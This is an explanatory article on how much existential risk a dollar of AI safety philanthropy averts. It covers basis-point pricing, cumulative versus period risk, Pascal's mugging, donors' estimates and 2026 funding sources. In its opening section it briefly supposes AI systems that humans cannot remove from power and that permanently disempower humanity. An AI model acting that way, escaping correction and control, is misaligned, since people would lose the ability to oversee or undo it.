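# How much existential risk a philanthropic dollar spent on AI safety averts, and whether the chances are too small to act on

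## What a basis point per billion dollars measures

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a disaster. Philanthropists who fund it cannot count the disasters their grants have prevented, so some of them, and some of the researchers who advise them, estimate how much the work lowers the probability of disaster and compare that with its cost. When donors discussed the question in 2021, one price that came up repeatedly was $100 million to reduce existential risk by one basis point. That figure depends on a definition of catastrophe, a unit of probability, a time span and a guess about what would have happened without the money.

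Existential risk is the probability of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's widely used 2013 definition, quoted in Thorstad (2023), *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, covers both the premature end of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The second category includes futures where people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, for example under AI systems that they cannot remove from power. It can also include human extinction, because if AI systems killed everyone and continued on their own, Earth-originating intelligent life would in a sense still exist, and the catastrophe on Bostrom's wording would be the lost potential.

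Anyone giving an estimate has to state whether it is for existential risk or extinction risk, because the price per basis point depends on which is used. Suppose an existential catastrophe has a one-in-four chance of being an extinction, and a program lowers both risks by the same proportion. Then $100 million per basis point of existential risk is equivalent to $400 million per basis point of extinction risk.

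### The units

A basis point (bp) is 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000. It measures an absolute change, so a fall in risk from 5% to 4.99% and a fall from 50% to 49.99% are both one basis point. Researchers often find it easier to guess at a relative change, such as "this program would remove a tenth of the risk", but converting that to basis points requires a starting level of risk. A tenth of a 5% risk is half a percentage point, or 50 bp, while a tenth of a 20% risk is 200 bp. Two people can therefore agree about how well a program works and still differ fourfold on its value in basis points, because one of them starts with a higher estimate of the risk.

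The basis point is the difference between the probability of catastrophe if the donor spends the money and the probability if the donor does not. Only one of those cases will happen, so the difference can only be estimated. It is also net of any risk the spending adds. A program with a 3 bp chance of averting a catastrophe and a 2 bp chance of causing one reduces expected risk by 1 bp, the same as a harmless program with a 1 bp chance of averting one.

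"Expected" here means averaged over all possible outcomes, with each weighted by its probability. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-basis-point cut in the risk that all of them die is worth 800,000 lives in expectation. That figure is an average, and the program would not save 800,000 people in any actual outcome. If it can do no harm, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everyone and a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives.

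A price of $100 million per basis point is equivalent to a risk reduction rate of 10 bp per $1 billion. Each dollar then reduces the probability of existential catastrophe by 10^-12, or one in a trillion (one in 10,000 divided by 100 million). Some authors count in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. A basis point is 100 microdooms, so at this price averting one microdoom costs $1 million.

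| Cost per basis point | Basis points per $1B | Probability per dollar | Probability per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100 | 10^-11 | 1 in 100,000 |
| $100 million | 10 | 10^-12 | 1 in 1 million |
| $1 billion | 1 | 10^-13 | 1 in 10 million |
| $10 billion | 0.1 | 10^-14 | 1 in 100 million |

The table treats every dollar as equally effective, which is reasonable for one donor's grants but misleading for very large sums. At $100 million per basis point, eliminating a 5% risk, or 500 basis points, would cost $50 billion, which hardly anyone believes. The best opportunities run out, and spending may not reduce some of the risk at all, so a price per basis point is best read as the price of the next basis point.

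### How large the risk from AI is

Recent expert estimates of the starting level of risk range from near zero to near certainty. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists higher individual estimates, including 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

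These numbers measure different outcomes over different periods. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which is well short of extinction. An Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next ten years above 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The most cited survey of AI researchers, from 2023, asked about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no time limit. The 1,321 answers to that question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so the baseline is 500 bp if we use the median and 1,620 bp if we use the mean. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language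 models the same question and got a median of 10%, with much less spread than among people. That agreement is weak evidence about the risk, since the models learned from overlapping human writing.

### This century and the whole future

A reduction of one basis point also has to be tied to a date. In the slow-progress case, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. One basis point is an eighth of the first figure and one two-hundredth of the last. A measure that postpones a catastrophe from 2029 to 2035 lowers the risk through 2030 but not the risk through 2100. An annual reduction can also be mistaken for a total one. Taking one basis point off the risk in every year for a century lowers the century's risk by nearly 100 bp, as long as the yearly risk is low.

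The largest gap is between the risk this century and the risk over humanity's whole future, which Thorstad calls period risk and cumulative risk. If the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, the chance of surviving *N* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*N*, and the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. Over many centuries, even a modest *r* makes extinction almost certain.

Thorstad criticizes a famous calculation by Bostrom. If humanity stays on Earth for another billion years with a population of one billion, there is room for about 10^16 lives. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by a mere millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad accepts the multiplication but objects to the word "mere". The reduction is worth 10^-8 of that entire future only if it lowers cumulative risk, which means giving humanity at least a 10^-8 chance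 of surviving all ten million centuries. That requires a risk per century of about 1.6 in a million by Thorstad's figure (solving the equation exactly gives 1.8). Many people who make this kind of argument put the risk this century at 15 to 20%, so the "mere" reduction would require making every century roughly a hundred thousand times safer than they believe this one to be.

The same calculation works for one basis point and a shorter future. Suppose humans could last another 800,000 years, or 8,000 centuries, roughly what remains if our species gets the million years often quoted for mammals. To have a one-in-10,000 chance of reaching the end, humanity would need a risk of about 11.5 bp per century. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the total existential risk this century at one in six, or 1,667 bp. Starting from there, reducing cumulative risk by a single basis point requires cutting the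 risk by about 1,655 bp in every one of the 8,000 centuries. If the possible future is 100 billion years long, the risk per century has to fall to about nine in a billion for the same chance of reaching the end.

A donor today can mostly affect only the first of those centuries. One basis point off this century's risk raises the chance of reaching the end by one basis point multiplied by the chance of getting through all the centuries that follow, so everything depends on how dangerous those are:

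| Risk in each later century | Chance of surviving the other 7,999 | Cumulative risk averted by 1 bp this century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | less than 10^-600 | effectively none |
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.0003 bp |
| 0.01% | 45% | 0.45 bp |
| 0.0001% | 99% | 0.99 bp |

The bottom row describes what philosophers call the Time of Perils, the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon drop to a very low level and stay there. If that is right, averting a basis point of risk this century is nearly equivalent to averting a basis point forever. Someone who thinks of advanced AI as a single dangerous period followed by safety is assuming a version of this hypothesis. Thorstad mostly sets it aside in this paper, but he thinks there are reasons to doubt it and points out that much of the case for reducing existential risk may rest on it.

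Reaching the end is a harsh test, since a humanity that lasts 300 centuries and then dies out has still had 300 centuries. Thorstad's model can also count the centuries lived before extinction. If the risk stays at *r* per century and each century of human life has the same value, then lowering this century's risk by an amount *f* adds *f*/*r* centuries in expectation. At a constant risk of 20%, a one-basis-point reduction now adds 0.0005 of a century, or about 18 days of human civilization. At a constant 1%, it adds a full year. A higher constant risk therefore weakens the case for reducing risk now, even though the people who make that case usually think the risk is high. A high risk confined to this century does not have this effect, which is again why the Time of Perils matters so much.

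Thorstad's argument applies to the step where someone multiplies the basis point by all the people who might ever live, not to the earlier claim that $100 million reduces *this century's* risk by one basis point. It also gives a practical reason to quote prices for this century only, since people alive now can do something about the dangers of the next few decades but very little about those a thousand centuries away.

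### Pascal's mugging

A trillionth per dollar is a very small number, and critics have compared this kind of giving to a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff persuades a man to give up his wallet. In *Pascal's Mugging*, the writer on AI Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are shorthand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is already about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of threes 7.6 trillion layers high, and 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger. Because a few symbols are enough to specify this number, a reasoner who gives simpler hypotheses higher probabilities cannot make the threat improbable enough to offset its size, and expected value favors paying. Yudkowsky would not pay, and he presented the case as an unsolved problem. In Bostrom's (2009) version,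 *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him with more money. Pascal refuses, because the more money the mugger promises, the less Pascal believes him. The mugger then claims magic powers and asks how likely Pascal thinks it is that he has them and will keep his word. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day, a gain of nearly 100 days in expectation, and Pascal hands it over.

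A donation to AI safety outwardly resembles Pascal's mugging, since a modest sum buys a small chance of a benefit that may include the whole human future. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes this comparison explicit with a story in which a new mugger tempts Pascal's descendant with research on existential risk.

At $100 million per basis point, a five-dollar gift has a one-in-200-billion chance of averting a catastrophe, which is 50,000 times the chance Pascal gives the mugger of keeping his promise in Bostrom's thought experiment. A $1 million grant has a one-in-a-million chance, and $1 billion of spending has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Issawiki's *Pascal's mugging and AI safety* summarizes the usual defense of AI safety work, which is that the chance of success is closer to 1% than to anything in the thought experiment, and that ordinary expected value reasoning works well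 enough at 1%. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* adds that people sometimes misapply the label to high-stakes cases regardless of the probability, and compares work on existential risk to voting in an election.

The defense is good as far as it goes, but the 1% has to be the chance for some large body of work, not for a five-dollar gift or, at these prices, a $1 million grant. Philosophers who would ignore very small probabilities disagree about where to draw the line. The size of the probability may also be the wrong test. Critics call a gift Pascalian when the only case for it is an enormous payoff multiplied by a probability that is too small to act on or too poorly grounded, and they disagree about which is the real fault. Pascal had no evidence for one in 10 quadrillion and gave that number only because the mugger pressed him for one. A skeptic can fairly ask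 whether anyone had better grounds for the $100 million figure.

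## What donors say they would pay for a basis point

The $100 million figure goes back to a question that Linch Zhang, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2021. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and its donors pay for much of the work on AI safety. Zhang asked how much of the movement's money it would be rational to spend to reduce existential risk by one basis point. The answers ran from $25 million to $100 trillion. Some of the spread came from disagreement about the facts, but most of it came from people answering different questions.

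### Three meanings of a dollar figure

Nuño Sempere, the forecaster who gave the highest answer in 2021, has since separated the questions involved. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026) first estimates what averting the risk is worth by multiplying the number of people who would live by the value of their remaining years. He values a year of life at $50,000 to $100,000 or more. A basis point of extinction risk represents 800,000 expected lives, so if each person has 40 years left, averting it would be worth $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion.

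The best giving in global health saves a life for about $5,000. At that rate, reducing existential risk by a basis point is worth $4 billion, even counting only people alive today. What the cheapest available reduction costs depends on which projects exist and how much money there is to spend on them, not on the value of a life.

Sempere explains the difference with headphones. He once estimated that a good pair was worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him in better mental health and productivity. He would pay $6,000 if he had no other choice, but that would be foolish when excellent headphones cost less than $500. Similarly, a donor who accepted $3 billion as the going rate for a basis point, while projects offering one for $100 million lacked funding, would get one basis point for money that could have bought 30.

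A donor deciding between malaria nets and AI safety needs the comparison with global health. One who has already settled on existential risk and is choosing among projects needs the price of the cheapest reduction in that risk. That price sets the funding bar, which is the most a donor would pay per basis point. Sempere suspects that people have overvalued projects by confusing this price with the global health comparison.

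His own 2021 answer shows how different the questions are. He assumed a steady population of *N* people, a willingness to pay *X* dollars for each year of a person's life, and a yearly discount rate *d*. The whole future is then worth *NX*/*d*, and a basis point is worth a ten-thousandth of that. With 7 billion people, $5,000 and 5%, a basis point is worth $70 billion. With 10 billion people, $10,000 and 3%, it is worth $333 billion, and cutting the discount rate to 0.01% raises that to $100 trillion. No donor has that much money, so these numbers cannot help anyone choose between two grants.

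### The 2021 answers

Zhang himself said he would fund a project at $100 million per basis point if the estimate behind it was resilient. He leaned toward funding at $300 million if the project could not wait. At $1 billion, he leaned against funding the work itself but thought research and seed funding made sense, because richer donors might appear later. He opposed funding projects that cost far more than $10 billion per basis point. His prices cover more than extinction, because he counted as an existential catastrophe anything that permanently leaves the future worth less than half of what it could have been.

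Zhang reached the $100 million figure by working backward from a single project, which he declined to name. Within a few years, people went from thinking it was not worth funding to thinking it was, without learning much new about it, so its cost per basis point was probably close to the bar for funding. He then adjusted for the chance that he was too fond of the project and for his optimism about how much money the movement would have. The figure is therefore inferred from what funders seemed willing to do, and it depends on an estimate of one project's effect that nobody else can check.

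Oliver Habryka, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives mostly to AI safety, made a "very rough gut estimate" that he would pay $1 billion for a basis point, and probably more for the next one. He thought the movement was already funding much more cost-effective projects, but he saw little hope of expanding them without losing what made them good, and money was plentiful.

Zach Stein-Perlman first put the price of a basis point at $50 million for well-directed spending on AI alignment research, AI governance research and movement building, and doubled it for spending that was less well directed. He then decided that he would not take $100 million away from existing organizations in exchange for one basis point, so he halved both figures, to $25 million and $50 million. He suspected that others had set their prices too high because they asked what sum would comfortably buy a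 basis point without also asking what sum they would give up for one.

Simon Skade based his whole answer on that kind of loss. He supposed the movement had $50 billion and guessed how likely an existential catastrophe would be over the next 100 years if part of the money disappeared. He calculated only the first price below, but the others follow from his guesses.

| Money lost | Risk over 100 years | Cost per basis point of the latest slice |
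|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | – |
| $2 billion | 10.13% | $154 million |
| $5 billion | 10.35% | $136 million |
| $10 billion | 10.8% | $111 million |
| $20 billion | 12% | $83 million |
| $50 billion | 17% | $60 million |

The least useful dollars would be cut first, so the highest price is the marginal one. Averaged over the whole $50 billion, a basis point costs $71 million, less than half the marginal price. Skade's answer is the only one of the five that separates the average effect from the marginal one. But every risk in the table is a guess, and a small change in the second row would change his marginal price a lot. If he had written 10.2% there instead of 10.13%, the marginal basis point would have cost $100 million.

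William Kiely worked backward from a conclusion, a method he said in advance was wrong. He started with the opinion of the effective altruism writer Benjamin Todd, who expected grants from the Long-Term Future Fund to be 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as grants in global health. If saving a child's life through global health costs $4,250, saving 800,000 lives, or about 0.01% of the world's population, costs $3.4 billion. Dividing by 100 and by 10 gives $34 million to $340 million per basis point of extinction risk. Kiely acknowledged that the method is circular, because anyone who believes Todd's multiple must already have a view on how much risk the grants avert. It also assumes that the whole multiple comes from lives saved in the next century. If Todd was also counting some benefit to future generations, the grants avert less risk per dollar and a basis point costs more.

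One reader asked Zhang whether his price also held for a small grant, say $100,000 for a one-in-ten-million chance of averting catastrophe. He said yes, but added that he did not know how anyone could robustly estimate such a small chance, and that at this scale the time spent finding and assessing a grant becomes a real part of its cost. The best example he could think of was asteroids, where the risk this century is around one in a million and a $100,000 project might remove a tenth of it. Astronomers can count asteroids and estimate how often they hit the Earth, but AI safety has no such record, so it is hard to say what would make an estimate for a $100,000 AI grant resilient in Zhang's sense.

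### Open Philanthropy's $20 billion

Zhang was puzzled that his numbers were so far from an estimate that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, had made public earlier that year. In January 2021, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst there, said in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* that saving the world would cost roughly $200 trillion in expectation. Dividing by 10,000 gives $20 billion per basis point, or 200 times Zhang's lower figure.

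The number came from what Cotra's team called the last dollar project. If a foundation funds the best opportunities first, its last dollar does the least good. A foundation that knew how much good that dollar would do could fund every better opportunity today and save the rest of its money. In global health, Open Philanthropy had a simple lower bound for the value of the last dollar, because the charity GiveDirectly can give almost any amount of cash to very poor people without running out of recipients. Cotra's team wanted something similar for existential risk, a project large enough to absorb the entire budget at a roughly constant return.

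They chose defenses against new diseases, since biology is expensive and AI research at the time had too few people to fund. The project would pay for vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, faster detection and large stockpiles, to cut the time between the appearance of a new pathogen and the first doses from several months or a year to perhaps a few weeks. Cotra assumed that civilization would eventually develop these defenses anyway, so the money would only bring the date forward, for example from 2041 to 2040, and remove part of one year's existential risk from pathogens. If the program cost $10 billion and averted half a basis point, the cost would be $20 billion per basis point.

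Cotra told 80,000 Hours that her team had meant the estimate to be conservative and that they thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective. The $200 trillion figure, which works out to $20 billion per basis point, is therefore an upper limit on the price. The team wanted to know whether the part of the foundation concerned with the long-term future could usefully spend all the money if it had to, and nobody at Open Philanthropy was proposing to pay that price for AI safety. They were already confident that the global health side could usefully spend all the money on things that did not look like a Pascal's mugging.

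At $20 billion per basis point, the pandemic project would cost $25,000 for each of the 800,000 lives it is expected to save, five times what the best global health charities spend to save a life. It is the better choice only for donors who also count future people.

### How one guess becomes a standard

In July 2023 Spencer Ericson, lead researcher at the British donor adviser SoGive, tried to turn these numbers into a standard for recommending charities. SoGive's existing standard for global health was £5,000 per life saved. Applied to extinction, that standard allowed spending from £4 billion per basis point, if only people alive now count, to £2.5 × 10^55, if everyone in a very large future counts. The second sum is more than 10^41 times all the money in the world. Because a standard that every project passes can't help choose between them, Ericson turned to what other people had said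 they would pay.

The medians of the low, central and high answers were $100 million, $1 billion and $5.17 billion per basis point. Ericson tentatively proposed $1 billion (about £750 million) as SoGive's "Longtermist Gold Standard". He suggested applying it to broad categories of work, because few projects publish estimates and those that do might be biased in their own favor. He also warned that the figures were too weak to support the most important decisions.

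The medians are less solid than they look. The $5.17 billion figure is evidently just the midpoint between $340 million, the top of Kiely's range from the method he called wrong, and $10 billion, the higher of two estimates from an anonymous contributor.

In September 2022 Zhang added a note to his answer, saying that the numbers were off the cuff and that he worried about people basing further work and large decisions on them. That could set off an information cascade, in which each person relies on earlier people's conclusions without adding evidence. This had already partly happened. According to Sempere, the researcher Thomas Kwa worked back from Zhang's estimate to derive a private list of prices for effective altruist projects. Stein-Perlman had seen Zhang's $100 million figure when he argued for a lower one, and SoGive's table included both.

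Zhang defended his figure by saying that others had reached similar numbers independently. A friend of his had divided the movement's total funds by the remaining risk, discounted the result for diminishing returns, and got a slightly smaller number. A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund other than Habryka had also named a similar figure in conversation. Because the friend used a different method, the rough agreement gives Zhang's figure some support. But the friend's method estimates what donors can afford, and Zhang's estimates what they seem prepared to fund, so both could be far from the actual cost of reducing risk by a basis point. Nobody in the discussion based an answer on measurements of how a project had changed the risk.

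Zhang thought the true cost was more likely to be above his range than below it. But he did not conclude that donors should pay more, because he considered overspending on weak projects a worse mistake than underspending.

### The least and the most anyone should pay

SoGive also commissioned Sempere to look for thresholds that did not depend on other people's opinions. He wrote the piece some years ago and published it in July 2026. He rejects copying other funders, partly because funders who defer to one another may all pass over a good project, each assuming the others know of a problem with it. He calculates two limits, and the estimate from a separate model of technical safety research falls between them.

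The lower limit starts from a deal that every donor in the field should accept. If all the money available could bring existential risk to zero, spending all of it would be a good outcome. The price per basis point in that deal is the total capital divided by the total risk in basis points:

cost per basis point = *C* / (10,000 × *r*)

where *C* is the capital and *r* the risk. Sempere put *C* between $3 billion and $15 billion, since Open Philanthropy had around $10 billion, not all of it for existential risk, and other funders might exist. He put *r* between 7% and 30% over roughly the next hundred years. The cheapest combination, $3 billion and 30%, gives $1 million per basis point, and the most expensive, $15 billion and 7%, gives $21 million. Treating both inputs as probability distributions, he got a mean of $5.4 million and a median of $4.2 million. Any project that beats this price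 deserves enthusiastic funding, in his view.

Under this formula, a donor who thinks the risk is higher should pay less for each basis point, because the same money has to cover more of them. Raising the estimate from 10% to 20% halves the price, which may seem backward. The formula also assumes that every basis point costs the same. In practice the early ones should be cheaper, so a donor who set the limit at $5.4 million per basis point from the start would expect too little of the best projects and probably too much of the later ones.

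Sempere bases his upper limit on how much humanity could spend if it had to. He imagines a "mega Manhattan project" that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years at $20,000 to $200,000 a year and cuts the risk from 100% to zero. At the geometric mean of each range, about 32 million people would work for 16 years at $63,000 a year, costing around $32 trillion in total, or a little over $3 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points. He argues that a project that costs more than this per basis point should get nothing, and that such a high price is a sign that the donor may be falling for a Pascal's mugging or paying for gross inefficiency.

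Sempere's upper limit of $3 billion is a median, while the $5.4 million he quotes for the lower limit is a mean. Using means for both puts the upper limit at $6.6 billion. A bigger problem is that the upper limit assumes an initial existential risk of 100%. If the risk is 10%, the same $32 trillion can remove at most 1,000 basis points, and each costs $32 billion. With the 7% to 30% risk that Sempere uses for his lower limit, the upper limit would be between $11 billion and $45 billion. Open Philanthropy's pandemic project fails his test at $3 billion but could pass the revised one. He also concedes that a limit on what humanity as a whole would pay does not strictly apply to a small group of donors who care more about the future. A price above the limit is a reason to be suspicious of a project, and the test works best for rejecting weak projects early.

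### The money available in 2026

The lower limit depends on how much money is available, which has changed a lot since Sempere chose his inputs. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, directed more than $1 billion that year. Over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, puts Moskovitz's fortune at about $12.4 billion in 2026. Much of this money will go to other causes. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) describes one large sum that Coefficient Giving has set aside for global health.

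The new money comes from Anthropic, the AI developer, whose seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. In January the pledge was worth about $21 billion, based on Forbes's estimate that each founder had about $3.7 billion (Fortune, 2026). By October it was worth close to $80 billion at the latest private share price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The company went public in November, and *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued the pledge at $112 billion. Each founder holds about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*), so every $1 rise in the share price adds about $1.3 billion to the pledge.

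*Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the total, into a public benefit fund. The shares were worth $70 billion at the offering price of $83. The table puts these sums into Sempere's formula.

| Capital counted | Total | Cost per bp at 30% risk | At 15% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
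| Sempere's low figure | $3 billion | $1 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| Sempere's high figure | $15 billion | $5 million | $10 million | $21 million |
| Moskovitz's fortune | $12.4 billion | $4 million | $8 million | $18 million |
| The same, plus a tenth of the founders' pledge | $23.6 billion | $8 million | $16 million | $34 million |
| The same, plus all of the pledge | $124 billion | $41 million | $83 million | $178 million |
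| The same, plus the public benefit fund | $195 billion | $65 million | $130 million | $278 million |

The last two rows are far too generous as forecasts because they assume every dollar goes to reducing existential risk. According to Faisal, the company's filing calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the amounts, timing and recipients open. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees, who may also become large donors, cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, and that nobody yet knows which causes they will favor. The company will match employees' gifts by up to three to one (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), so their choices could direct more money than their own shares would provide. A tenth of the founders' pledge may be a better forecast than all of it, but that is a guess about seven people's intentions.

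The risk in the formula may also change. Anthropic's shares will probably do best if AI advances quickly, and the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought that fast progress made a catastrophe five times as likely. If progress is fast, then, both the money and the risk would grow, and the affordable price per basis point would rise by less than the table suggests.

If we hold the risk at 15%, though, the bar rises through 2026. Moskovitz's fortune and the founders' full pledge come to $33 billion in January, which allows $22 million per basis point. The same calculation gives $61 million in October and $83 million in November, after the public offering. A research program that costs $50 million and averts one basis point would therefore miss the bar in January and clear it in October, although its one-in-10,000 chance of averting a catastrophe hasn't changed. With more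 money, donors can fund projects that do less good per dollar. To clear the bar, a $1 million grant needs about a one-in-220,000 chance of averting a catastrophe in January, but only about one in 830,000 in November.

Even at the higher price, there may not be enough projects to fund. Cotra told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that Open Philanthropy's main bottleneck in this area was finding people to fund, and Sempere notes that money may not be what is scarce. If the cheapest basis point costs $1 billion, as Habryka intuitively guessed, then $124 billion buys at most 124 basis points, or 1.24 percentage points, and leaves most of a 15% risk in place. Finding out which price is closer to the truth requires estimating how much the work changes the risk.

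## Estimates that divide up the field's total effect

Several people have estimated the effect of AI safety work by guessing how much risk the whole field has removed and dividing the cost of the work by that amount:

cost per basis point = (people × years worked × cost per person per year) / basis points removed

Sempere prefers this to modeling one researcher at a time. For a single person, he would have to estimate the chance that a line of research is sound and the chance that it then averts a catastrophe nobody else would have averted. The product would be too small for him to judge intuitively, while the effect of the whole field is large enough to argue about. People choosing careers want a related number, the probability that one more researcher averts a catastrophe. *How much does work in AI safety help the world* introduced an interactive tool for estimating it. Most of the estimates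 below come from people interested in careers, so converting them to a price also requires a guess at what a researcher costs.

### Sempere's model of technical research

Sempere had in mind a donor who pays for a few talented PhD students to do technical research, for instance through MATS, which trains new safety researchers under mentors. He assumed that the field has removed 0.01% to 2% of existential risk (1 to 200 bp). He also assumed that it has 300 to 10,000 people, who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and have worked in it for 3 to 7 years on average.

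He explains the first range in a footnote. He put the reduction above 0.01% because he thought it was not completely insignificant. He was sure it was below 5%, so he chose 2% as a reasonable ceiling. For the number of people, he started from a 2022 estimate of 100 to 800 full-time workers, then raised it to allow for growth and for useful research under other names.

The most favorable values give $63 million for 200 basis points, or $315,000 per basis point, and the least favorable give $10.5 billion per basis point. Either result requires every input to be at its extreme. Sempere's simulation, which combines values from across the ranges, gave a narrower spread of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of $26.7 million.

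SoGive suspected that the field had removed more risk than this, with fewer people and much shorter careers, which would make each basis point of risk reduction cheaper. It also suspected that each person costs more, which would raise the cost. Sempere counted only the field's benefits and left out the possibility that it did net harm. He proposed the result as a benchmark, since a donor might as well fund technical research instead of a project that averts less risk per dollar.

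### Why the mean price is $94 billion

The mean price in the same simulation was $93.8 billion per basis point, about 3,500 times the median. The price is a cost divided by an effect, so it becomes enormous when a random draw puts the effect close to zero, and a few such draws outweigh all the others in the mean.

Suppose a $100 million program is equally likely to avert 10 basis points of risk or 0.01. Its price per basis point is either $10 million or $10 billion, for a mean of about $5 billion. But the program averts about 5 basis points in expectation, at about $20 million per basis point. Donors who want to avert the most risk in expectation should therefore average the basis points per dollar. Sempere also gives this average, which is 0.136 basis points per $1 million. Its inverse is $7.4 million per basis point, well below the median price.

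The $94 billion figure is unstable. The simulated prices had a standard deviation of $70 trillion, and a second run could give a very different mean. Sempere writes that he often uses lognormal distributions for unbounded quantities and beta distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. If we do the same and treat each of his ranges as a 90% interval, we get his 0.136 bp per $1 million almost exactly, so this is probably what he did. The fitted beta distribution has a mean of about 59 bp, but it puts so much probability near zero that the mean of its inverse is infinite. The simulation returned a finite mean only because it stopped after a finite number of draws.

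Averaging basis points per dollar has its own weakness, because ignorance can make a grant look better. If we don't know how many people are in the field, the average has to include the possibility that there are very few and that each has done a great deal. Sempere's uncertainty about the headcount makes the expected effect per dollar about three-quarters higher than if the headcount were fixed at 1,700, the geometric midpoint of his range. Fixing it raises the cost of a basis point from $7.4 million to $13 million. His ranges also appear to be independent, in which case a field of 300 people is as likely to have removed two percentage points of risk as a field of 10,000.

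### From basis points to minutes of work

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, uses the same method to estimate the value of an hour of a researcher's time. The low estimate assumes that 8.3 billion people have 40 years left to live and that extinction would come in 30 years, so averting it would save each of them 10 years, or 83 billion years in total. It also assumes that 10,000 researchers working for 20 years have a 1% chance of lowering the risk by 1%. The expected saving is 8.3 million years of life, or about 40 for each year one researcher works.

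The middle estimate assumes that extinction is only 10 years away and that people would otherwise live longer, which puts about 500 billion years of life at stake. Over five years, 2,500 researchers have a 50% chance of lowering the risk by 5%, so each year of one person's work saves a million years of life on average. If 40 years count as one life, a researcher saves one life per year of work in the low estimate and one every five minutes in the middle estimate. The author also planned a high estimate, in which everyone lives until the heat death of the universe, but abandoned it because the numbers were too large to compute.

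Most of the gap between the two results comes from the guess about how much risk the field removes. In expectation, the researchers remove 1 basis point of risk in the low estimate and 250 in the middle one. At $100,000 per person per year, the cost per basis point is $20 billion in the low estimate and $5 million in the middle one. The calculation also treats a 5% reduction as five percentage points. If the author meant 5% of a 20% risk, the middle estimate rises to $25 million per basis point.

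### The size and budget of the field

The April post used a figure of 2,500 people working on AI safety. Its author had heard in several conversations that the number was about 2,000, and raised it to allow for growth. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), which presents a career calculator built by a first-year university student, estimates that the field had about 1,100 people in September 2025. About 600 did technical work, and 500 did other work such as policy and advocacy. The number of technical workers was growing by about 21% a year. The count mostly covers organizations devoted to safety. It includes only 85 technical staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined, and it misses many academics.

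A stricter definition gives a much smaller field. A commenter on *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* puts the number of people doing "direct alignment work" at a few hundred. One reader of the April post asked whether most safety researchers were actually working on product safety, and the author replied that anyone who thought only 200 of them were doing worthwhile work could adjust the estimate. Dividing by 200 instead of 2,500 makes the estimated effect of each of those people 12.5 times as large. The cost of averting a basis point of risk stays the same for a donor who can't tell which 200 they are and has to fund all 2,500.

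Spending has grown much faster than the workforce. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide from a charitable grants platform, lists 13 funders that together gave about $566 million in 2025 and are expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026.

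These totals are rough. Some funders give to others on the list, so the same money can appear twice. The 2026 figure includes $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation, which hasn't published a list of its grants for this work. Some of the money will pay for work in later years. For example, Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for the research group Redwood Research over two years. But the list leaves out what AI companies and governments themselves spend on safety.

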